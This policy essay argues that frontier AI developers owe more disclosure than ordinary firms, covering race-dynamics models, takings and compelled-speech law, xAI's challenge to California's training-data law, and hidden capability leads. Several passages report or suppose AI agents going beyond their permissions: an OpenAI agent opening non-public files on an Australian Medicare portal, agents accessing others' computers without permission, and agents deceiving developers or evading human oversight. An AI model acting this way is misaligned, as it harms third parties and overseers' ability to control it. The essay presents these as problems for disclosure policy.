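A developer might also try to protect its weights by keeping its security measures secret. Cryptographers have distrusted this approach since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Secrecy can also hide weak defenses. For example, a rule against discussing systems for detecting dishonest employees would most benefit a company that has no such system.

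*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, accepts that security can be a reason against transparency. But it calls openness about how well developers protect unreleased weights, including from insiders, "a clear priority". Researchers have already listed useful measures, such as access controls and the detection of insider threats, but outsiders can't tell whether leading developers use them. The report adds that in some cases, informing only a government agency or a certified auditor may be appropriate.

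Some details would help an attacker, such as which servers have no intrusion detection. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* offers a sensible compromise. Developers would describe their security programs to the public in general terms, give a designated agency the details on request, and have a channel for reporting distillation attacks to that agency. Even this compromise asks more of developers than the parity view does.

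### Showing spies where to aim

A spy agency has limited time and staff, so it would like to know which developer has the most valuable model. The NSA, CISA and FBI said that Chinese companies try to distill the best capabilities of each American model, which means they already choose targets by strength. But they can find a released model's strengths by using it or reading published test scores. They also seem to consider how well a target defends itself. According to IBTimes UK, sources cited in the press said that Chinese labs turned toward OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defenses.

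Outsiders could learn more from disclosures about an unreleased model than about a released one, because they can't try it themselves. If a foreign intelligence service is dividing its efforts among five American companies, and one announces that a model still in testing can break into well-defended networks without help, the service will know where to concentrate. According to techtrenches.dev, an unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, on the day the company announced it. The timing doesn't prove that the announcement attracted the group, and using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but it is reasonable to worry that disclosure could help attackers choose targets.

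This argument concerns when companies disclose and in how much detail. A developer could tell the government immediately and the public after it has strengthened its security. Anthropic's behavior suggests that general statements do little harm even before then. It announced that it wanted better protection for its weights before it trained its next model, and Amodei said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. Spies could infer from these statements that Anthropic's defenses had been weaker than it wanted, but not how to breach them.

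### Why knowing about rivals can make a race more dangerous

News that a developer is ahead might cause harm even if it contains nothing a thief or an engineer could use. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical game to show how it could.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It also chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions matter.

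A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone. They find it under three conditions:

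- With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.
- With private information, each team knows only its own capability.
- With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. If the teams have no information, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster if it wins. Since it wins half the time, the expected loss is also 0.005, and the team gains nothing by cutting precautions. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

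With private information, the equilibrium safety level is *x*/(1 + *e*), where *x* is the team's capability. When *e* is 1, that is half the team's capability. A strong team can take precautions and still expect to win, while a weak team takes fewer to improve its chances. As long as µ is at least 1 + *e*, the average risk across the teams' possible capabilities is (1 + *e*)²/(3µ²), which is 1/3 when *e* is 1 and µ is 2.

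With public information, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage in capability, *d*. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the other team must set its own safety level slightly below *s* − *d*, and it then succeeds with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* is *d*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If *d* is larger than *e*, the leader can be completely safe. The average risk is *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²), or 5/12.

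The table gives the chance of disaster in this example when the leading team's capability is 1.5.

| What the teams know | Rival's capability is 1.4 | Rival's capability is 0.4 | Average over all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 90% | 0% | 42% |

Public information removes the danger when the rival is far behind but makes it much worse when the rival is close. Here the harm outweighs the benefit on average, and by more as µ grows. The winner takes large risks under private information only if it is weak, which means both teams must be weak. Under public information, the teams only have to be close, which happens more often.

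In this model, publication sometimes makes the race safer. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, averaging the same safety rules over all possible capabilities gives a risk of 5/9 with private information and 5/12 with public information. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to agree to slow down. The race is always safest when teams have no information, even about their own capabilities, but a company can't create that condition by declining to publish, since it still knows a good deal about its own models. A disclosure law can only move developers from private information toward public information, and which is safer depends on the race.

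### When openness makes a race safer

In Armstrong's game, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with an element of luck. Two states race, and each has a performance *k*, equal to its capability minus its safety level. The first state wins with probability

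exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the game becomes Armstrong's.

In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. When luck matters more, cutting precautions does less to improve a state's chance of winning. States that know they are close in capability quickly become more careful, while states that know only their own capability respond more slowly, and the weak ones keep gambling. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities reduces risk early in research or in new fields, where nobody can be sure what will work. They favor private information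 in the last stage of a race or in an established field.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that buildup. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, instead led Americans to speed up their program by showing them that they were close behind. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These examples fit the theory but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

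Frontier AI has some features of a decisive race. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Rivalry between the two governments is intense. If further progress depends mainly on computing power, a small advantage may matter a lot, and publicly revealing a narrow lead could be dangerous. If it depends on new ideas, luck will matter more, and publication could make the race less intense. Nobody knows how large *m* is for AI, so neither game supports a confident claim that disclosure will worsen the race.

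Disclosure rules would also change less than the games assume. Rivals can already measure released models, so a rule could reveal only what a developer knows about its unreleased ones. Developers often volunteer this information when it flatters them. A company that tells investors how fast its AI is speeding up its research has already given foreign governments a reason to hurry, and a published account of the model's dangers would add little to that. Rivals would learn nothing from a confidential disclosure unless it leaked.

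### What rivals can't use or already know

Much of what the public might want to know would not help anyone build or steal a model, such as how people use it, whether its developer follows its own safety policy, and what went wrong in an incident after the company has fixed the flaw. The claims about copying and spying don't justify withholding any of this.

Research speed-up is a harder case, because a statement that AI has doubled a company's pace of research could alarm a rival government even though it contains no instructions. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic nonetheless let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, publish an estimate of roughly that size in November 2026, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic evidently thought the evidence was more dangerous to publish than the estimate, and a disclosure rule could likewise require companies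 to publish such estimates while letting them withhold the evidence.

Secrecy also does little good against a rival that already has the information. During the Second World War, the American government hid its atomic bomb project from its own citizens, but Soviet spies infiltrated it and passed Moscow information that the American public did not have. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

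The same could happen with an unreleased AI model. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a foreign service has already stolen the results of a company's internal tests. Withholding the results would certainly keep them from the public, but would have at most a 60% chance of keeping them from that service. The more likely a company thinks such theft is, the less it should expect to gain by withholding results from the public.

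Secrecy can still be useful after a foreign government has stolen a company's secrets. Other governments and criminals may not have them, and a spy may have an incomplete or doubtful copy that an official statement would confirm. Companies also often don't know whether anyone has broken in, so they can't publish only what has been stolen and protect the rest. Weights and training methods are worth keeping secret even if there is only a modest chance that a rival doesn't have them yet. For a general statement about what a model can do, the remaining benefit of secrecy is small and has to be weighed against the public's interest in knowing.

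### Telling the government

National security is a good reason for a company to keep some information from the public, but a strange reason to keep it from the government, since national security is the government's responsibility. Officials can't protect a model, or judge how much harm its theft would do, if they don't know that it exists.

The American government has already asserted this interest. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing only undefined national security concerns, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, The Next Web reported. Whether or not the order was wise, a government prepared to intervene so bluntly will make better decisions with good information.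 Anthropic has proposed that developers report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Defenders of parity can reply that governments leak and are themselves targets. The atomic bomb secrets that reached Moscow came from a government project, one of the most closely guarded in history. A stronger argument is that an office with confidential reports from every developer would be a more attractive target than any one company, and a single break-in could expose them all.

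But companies are targets too. Anthropic found 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, which is a reason to doubt that secrets are always safer with a developer than with an agency. The risk also depends on which agency receives the information. Under SB 53, developers send summaries of internal risk to California's emergency services office, which lacks an intelligence agency's experience of keeping foreign spies out. An American developer that reports to the EU's AI Office is informing a foreign authority, and an argument based on American security gives it no reason to do that.

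A company can tell an agency that its model is able to attack power grids, that the model now does much of the company's research, and that the weights are poorly protected, without handing over the weights or the training methods. Someone who stole that report would learn which company to attack next, which is a serious risk, but they would still have to break into the company to get the model.

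## The argument that obeying the law is enough

Another argument for the parity view is that a company owes the public only the disclosure the law requires, and that people who want more should persuade their representatives to change the law. A developer gives up few secrets when it reports a dangerous capability to the government in confidence, but that doesn't prove it has to report it.

### Why leave the question to legislatures

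The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for this position in a 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that an executive works for the shareholders, so if she spends their money on a social cause, she is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds. He considered this a government's job, one that nobody had elected her to do. He suspected that people who press companies to take on such duties are trying to get what they couldn't persuade voters to support.

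Suppose a legislature debates and rejects a bill that would make developers publish their internal test results. If activists then shame a developer into publishing them anyway, a small group has reversed a decision that was everyone's to make.

The argument then appeals to equality before the law. The English jurist A. V. Dicey, in his *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), held that the state may punish people only for breaking an established law and that the same law binds everyone. Condemning a developer for breaking an unwritten rule is unfair in a similar way, though it isn't punishment in Dicey's sense. The company can't know in advance what would satisfy its critics, and its rivals may escape criticism for the same conduct. Under a statute, every company can know what it must disclose, and a court can decide whether it has complied.

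The argument's last step is that demands for openness apply to those who rule. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret, and he had governments in mind. A government can tax and imprison people who never agreed to its rules, which is why freedom-of-information laws cover government agencies and not ordinary businesses. A developer, by contrast, sells a service that customers can cancel if they distrust it. This step assumes that no company has power like a state's.

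Some theories of legitimacy support the argument by holding that the right to rule comes from an authorized procedure. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber described a kind of authority, typical of modern states, that people accept because officials act under properly enacted rules. Weber described this belief without defending it. Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) defends the authority of laws passed by majority vote, on the grounds that people disagree in good faith about justice but still need common rules, and that a majority vote gives each person's opinion equal weight. Thomas Christiano adds in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that someone who overrides a democratic decision treats her own judgment as worth more than her fellow citizens'.

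These theories explain why a company must obey a disclosure law it dislikes. They give the company less support when the law is silent, because the legislature may never have heard of the practice in question, rather than having debated a duty and rejected it. Friedman didn't think obeying the law was enough, either. He also wanted companies to follow "ethical custom" and compete without deception.

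### When forced disclosure takes property

In the United States, a company can also argue that the Constitution forbids some disclosure laws. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a trade secret is property, a law that makes a company publish one may be a taking. A state could still demand the secret if it paid compensation.

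The Supreme Court at first gave secrecy little weight. In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), a table syrup maker objected that Kansas rules requiring its label to state the proportions of the ingredients would reveal its recipe. The Court ruled for Kansas, holding that a seller has no constitutional right to sell goods without giving the public fair information about what they are.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. To register a pesticide, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its safety research, which the agency could then use when it considered competitors' applications. Before 1972, the statute did not guarantee confidentiality. From 1972 to 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute guaranteed their protection. After 1978, it specified how the agency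 could use and publish applicants' data. The Court held that only the 1972–1978 guarantee gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy, so the government might owe compensation for data submitted then. A company that submits data knowing the terms, and gets a valuable license in return, has no takings claim when the government follows those terms.

Companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, and the state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce risks to health. The federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) describes this as the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. But the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One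 thought that publishing a secret destroys all its value and is therefore automatically a taking. The other weighed the companies' financial loss, their reasonable expectations when they invested, and the character of the government's action, as the Supreme Court had done in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978).

The two results are hard to reconcile because cigarette additives and syrup recipes are similar. But the syrup maker relied on the right to due process, and the Court decided that case before developing its modern tests for takings.

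For AI, the doctrine protects some information much better than others. A law that made a developer publish its weights would destroy a very valuable secret, and the developer would have a strong claim to compensation. A confidential report keeps the secret intact, so it is hard to see what the government would have taken. A company's expectations when it invested also matter, and Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that those expectations are still forming. A company that invests in training a model in 2027 will already know about SB 53.

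Legislators can reduce the risk further. Musser suggests that they avoid promising secrecy they may later want to withdraw, and that they let an arbitrator set compensation, as the pesticide statute did. Some scholars object that a state may not make a company give up property to get a license. Courts haven't settled how broadly that objection applies.

### When a disclosure law compels speech

The First Amendment protects companies' right not to speak as well as their right to speak. How strongly it protects the right not to speak depends on the kind of statement the law requires.

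*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set the easiest test for governments to meet. An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility. A state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

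In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this test to a California law that required licensed pregnancy centers opposed to abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost public services, including abortion. It refused because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court added that it wasn't questioning the legality of traditional health and safety warnings or of factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

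A statement that a model helped testers plan a cyberattack is factual and concerns the developer's own product, so it is more like the disclosure about court costs than the notice about abortion. A required statement that the model threatens humanity would be much easier to challenge.

Whom a company must disclose to also matters, according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An Oregon law requires drug makers to report information about prices and costs to the state, which publishes some of it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, Koh (2025) wrote the opinion that reversed the drug makers' victory on their free speech and takings claims. *What you don't know can hurt you*, on the legal blog Part of the Appeal, explains that under this decision a duty to report to the government faces strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, only if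 it requires a political or ideological statement. A duty to address the public directly generally faces strict scrutiny unless it concerns commercial speech. If other courts agree, confidential disclosure will be safer from both speech and takings challenges.

The takings half of the case settled less than it might seem to, because Oregon hadn't published any trade secrets, as the property-law blog inversecondemnation notes. The drug makers' trade association asked the Supreme Court to review the case and consider whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay protected (PhRMA, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, filed a supporting brief because it was fighting a different disclosure law (*Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*, 2026).

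### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about the data they use to train generative AI. It has no revenue threshold, so it covers small developers as well as frontier ones. Under Civil Code section 3111, a developer that makes such a system available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that addresses twelve topics. These include the data's source or owner, the number of data points (which can be a general range), when the data were collected, whether they were bought or licensed, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also say whether it used synthetic data and whether it cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defense systems, but applies to any other system released since the start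 of 2022. Unlike SB 53, it has no exemption for trade secrets.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day, it posted a short disclosure that it said gave away nothing valuable. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that rivals would use the summary to find and buy whatever data they lacked. The company gives the example of a legal AI model trained on less obvious sources of court documents, which a competitor could easily copy once it knew about them. xAI began building models in early 2023, and a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, so the company says it invested in the expectation that its secrets would be safe. It also argues that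 the law compels speech and should face strict scrutiny. As for vagueness, it says it can't tell whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could therefore sue. But PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found its trade secret claims too abstract. xAI had explained why datasets can be valuable, but had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the judge acknowledged that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. A company can't reasonably be expected to publish a secret to prove it has one, but courts often let litigants file such details under seal.

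xAI came closer to winning on its speech claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people choose between products. For instance, someone who wants medical answers may care whether a model was trained on medical data. He leaned toward the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which is harder for the state to meet than *Zauderer* but easier than strict scrutiny. The state has to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. He also thought the list of topics made the law clear enough for now.

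So Bernal held only that xAI hadn't yet shown it would have to publish any trade secrets, not that California can force companies to publish them. Hattingh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, and it would be surprising if that level of detail revealed a valuable secret.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A free-speech organization at Columbia University took the state's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that provide accurate information about commercial products.

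The Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of xAI at the November 18 hearing and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure, Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, and even if California won, the rest of the lawsuit would remain undecided.

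The climate ruling let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the court was more comfortable with direct measurements than with forecasts, a law that makes AI developers publish test results will be less likely to be blocked than one that makes them publish estimates of catastrophic risk.

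Some of xAI's arguments would help a state defend a safety law. The company complains that AB 2013 doesn't make developers warn the public about dangers, and says consumers learn more from tests of a finished model than from its training data. A law that required warnings and test results would meet both complaints.

### The law can always require more

The argument from legality is about who should decide how much companies disclose, and it doesn't settle the amount. Under this argument, developers could stay silent when California had no AI disclosure law, and they must comply now that the state has SB 53. If the legislature required twice as much disclosure next year, they would have to comply with that too, within constitutional limits.

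A defender of parity can accept this and reply that companies should disclose what the law requires, and that elected representatives should decide how much that is. This is a good answer to an activist who claims to know better than the legislature, but it gives a company no reason to oppose a new disclosure bill. The company would need an argument about the bill's effects, such as that it would discourage research or help spies.

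### The files on the Medicare portal

Legislators also have to know what they are regulating, and secrecy can keep them from finding out. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later.

Several laws deal with incidents of roughly this kind, but it is hard to find one that clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner.

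| Law | Who must report | Why it probably didn't require earlier notice to Australia |
|---|---|---|
| US state data-breach laws | Companies that hold certain personal data | The files were on someone else's system |
| SEC cybersecurity rule | Listed companies | OpenAI wasn't listed, and the rule covers a company's own systems |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Opening files isn't enough to make an incident reportable, and reports go to California |
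| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | It doesn't take effect until 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | It is aimed at serious harm, and reports go to EU authorities |
| Australia's data-breach scheme | Organizations that hold personal information | The duty falls on the holder of the files, which may not have known |

Some of these answers depend on facts about the incident. If the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, SB 53 would have required the company to report the incident within 15 days of learning about it. A report on September 10 would then have been late if the company had learned of the incident before August 26. The report would still have gone to California's emergency services office, which has no duty to pass it to the Australian government.

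Ordinary liability law might fill part of the gap. American courts sometimes require a person who has put others in danger to take reasonable care to prevent the harm, which can mean warning them. But that duty mainly concerns physical injury. The Justice Department could also prosecute a company for recklessly allowing an AI system to commit a crime, according to Merken and Scarcella. But the threat of prosecution doesn't require a company to notify the victim, and may lead it to disclose as little as possible.

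If the law is all that matters, OpenAI may have been free to wait longer or to say nothing. A defender of parity could answer that the company needed time to find out what had happened, since a mistaken warning also causes trouble. That would justify some delay, but not a right to stay silent.

The better answer is that legislatures can hold hearings, subpoena documents and pass laws before they know every danger. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers are taking reasonable precautions. California lawmakers knew little about the inside of AI companies when they passed SB 53, but they still required regular summaries of internal risk.

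Subpoenas work best when someone already suspects a problem. Unless Australian officials had noticed the intrusion themselves, nobody had a reason to ask OpenAI about it in August. A standing duty to report solves this, because the company has to disclose without being asked. But the legal form of the parity view rules out a standing duty for AI developers. Anyone who relies on this answer has to accept at least one special disclosure duty, if only so that legislators can decide on the others.

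The incident also shows a limit of theories that trace legitimacy to voting. Waldron and Christiano explain why a citizen should accept a law she had an equal say in making. Australians had no say in California's disclosure rules, or in Congress's failure to pass any. Australia can regulate companies that do business there, as the EU does, but until it does, OpenAI can't claim that Australians chose to let it stay silent.

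### When companies help write the law

Friedman's argument works best if companies take the rules as given, but AI developers also try to influence those rules. In August 2024, OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and held developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

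If a company helps defeat a disclosure bill and then argues that it owes no disclosure because no law requires it, it is relying partly on its own influence. The company also knows more about its models than legislators do, so if it tells them that the models have never escaped its controls, they may have to vote without being able to check.

Supporters of the parity view can say that companies have a right to lobby, that safety groups lobby too, and that legislators hear from many people with private interests. They are right that lobbying doesn't make a law illegitimate. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 may not have caused the veto, and Anthropic supported SB 53. But the more a company hides from legislators while it argues against a rule, the less it can claim that their decision reflects the public's judgment.

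### Heath's limit on the pursuit of profit

The philosopher Joseph Heath accepts much of Friedman's view but thinks that companies owe more than obedience to the law. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he asks why people may pursue profit in business more single-mindedly than would be acceptable in private life. He answers that competition between profit-seeking companies tends to give people what they want at the lowest cost. Economists can show that markets work this well only under demanding conditions. For example, buyers have to know what they are buying, and sellers can't push their costs onto strangers.

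When these conditions do not hold, a company can make money without producing the benefits that justify the pursuit of profit. Heath argues that companies should not exploit such market failures, even when the law allows it, because no legislature can anticipate them all. Among other things, he wants companies to reduce the information gap between themselves and their customers, limit harm to third parties, and not oppose regulation that corrects market failures.

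Suppose two developers sell agents that work equally well. One spends heavily to stop its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. The other finds that its agents do this, hides it and charges less. Customers can't see the difference, so they choose the cheaper agent, and the company gains business by hiding the problem. Many of the people harmed won't be customers of either company, so they can't protect themselves by canceling a subscription.

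Heath's reasoning doesn't require a developer to publish its training methods, because keeping them secret helps correct another market failure, the shortfall in research that Arrow described. Keeping quiet about a dangerous defect doesn't encourage research, except perhaps into agents that nobody would buy if they knew about the defect.

A critic can object that buyers never have perfect information. A used-car dealer knows more about the car than the buyer does, and nobody expects him to publish everything he knows. Warranties, reviews and independent tests also protect customers. But Heath doesn't demand perfect information, and those protections work poorly when only the seller knows about a defect and it harms someone other than the customer.

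The objection that Heath's duty applies to every company is harder to answer. If it does, frontier developers owe more than the law requires, but on the same terms as every other company, and a modified version of the moral form of the parity view still holds. On that version, OpenAI owed Australia prompt notice whether or not a statute required it, and a maker of ordinary network software would have owed the same notice if its product had opened the same files.

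## The argument that no company could hide a decisive lead

Some people worry that a frontier AI developer could gain a decisive lead, an advantage in AI so large that rivals and governments could no longer check the company, before anyone outside noticed. A maker of network software can break into other people's computers by accident, but it is unlikely to become too powerful for its government to restrain. If a frontier developer could do so unnoticed, that difference could justify special disclosure duties.

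Defenders of the parity view have three reasons to think no company could secretly gain a decisive lead. They argue that leads in AI last only months, that a company couldn't keep a large one secret, and that better AI doesn't by itself give anyone power over other people. If any of these claims were certain, there would be no need to worry about a hidden lead, so someone who takes that worry seriously has to cast doubt on all three.

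### How long leads last

Frontier developers catch up with each other quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download its weights.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because, he said, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average Chinese lag of about seven months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,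 thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether Chinese companies could advance the frontier themselves.

The lag is surprisingly short, given that American companies have far more computing power, the most important input to frontier models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation from American models closes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain a little more in other ways. For example, they can wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

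Chinese companies may keep up partly because American companies release their models. A developer that stopped releasing them would leave its followers with less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, the true gap would probably stay the same or widen. Holding models back would matter less between American rivals, which have similar amounts of computing power and don't depend on copying each other. But the short leads of the past few years arose while the leading companies were selling most of their best models, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the companies stopped.

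### How quickly secrets get out

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally learned in detail how it worked within about a year. According to Mansfield, information spread when engineers changed jobs or talked to friends at other firms, when suppliers and customers passed on what they knew, and when rivals read patents and took products apart.

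A firm can know about an invention without being able to build on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how fast ideas spread between firms, and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures probably overstate the delay, because a firm has to do and publish new work before it can cite anyone.

Even Mansfield's shorter figures give the parity view little support, because a year is longer than the measured gap between American and Chinese models. His study suggests that a company can't keep a technical lead secret for a decade, but a frontier developer might need to keep one secret for only six months.

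A small group can keep a discovery secret for decades. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out that two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but American academics had independently published the same ideas by 1977. GCHQ was therefore ahead for only a few years, which suggests that leads are short even when they can be hidden.

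A frontier developer employs thousands of people, and some of them talk to reporters. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Politicians reacted quickly. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act.

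Leaks like this make it hard for a company to hide that it has a much better model, but they don't reveal how much better it is. Nobody gave Mills a test score or said how far ahead the models were, so her readers couldn't tell whether the companies were three months or three years ahead of the public, or which company was further ahead.

Outsiders can also watch for chips and electricity. A large data center takes many months to build, needs permits and a grid connection, and shows up in satellite images. This makes it hard to conceal a lead that comes from having more computing power. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training. If a company moved more of its chips to research, or found a training method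 that needed a tenth as many, its data centers would look the same in satellite images.

### Models that stay inside the company

The usual measures of who is ahead count a model only from its release, so they miss the internal-external gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's estimate to account for this, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two-month figure is the author's personal guess.

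The gap between a company's internal and public models isn't new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its public product in December 2022 would have underestimated its best model by a generation.

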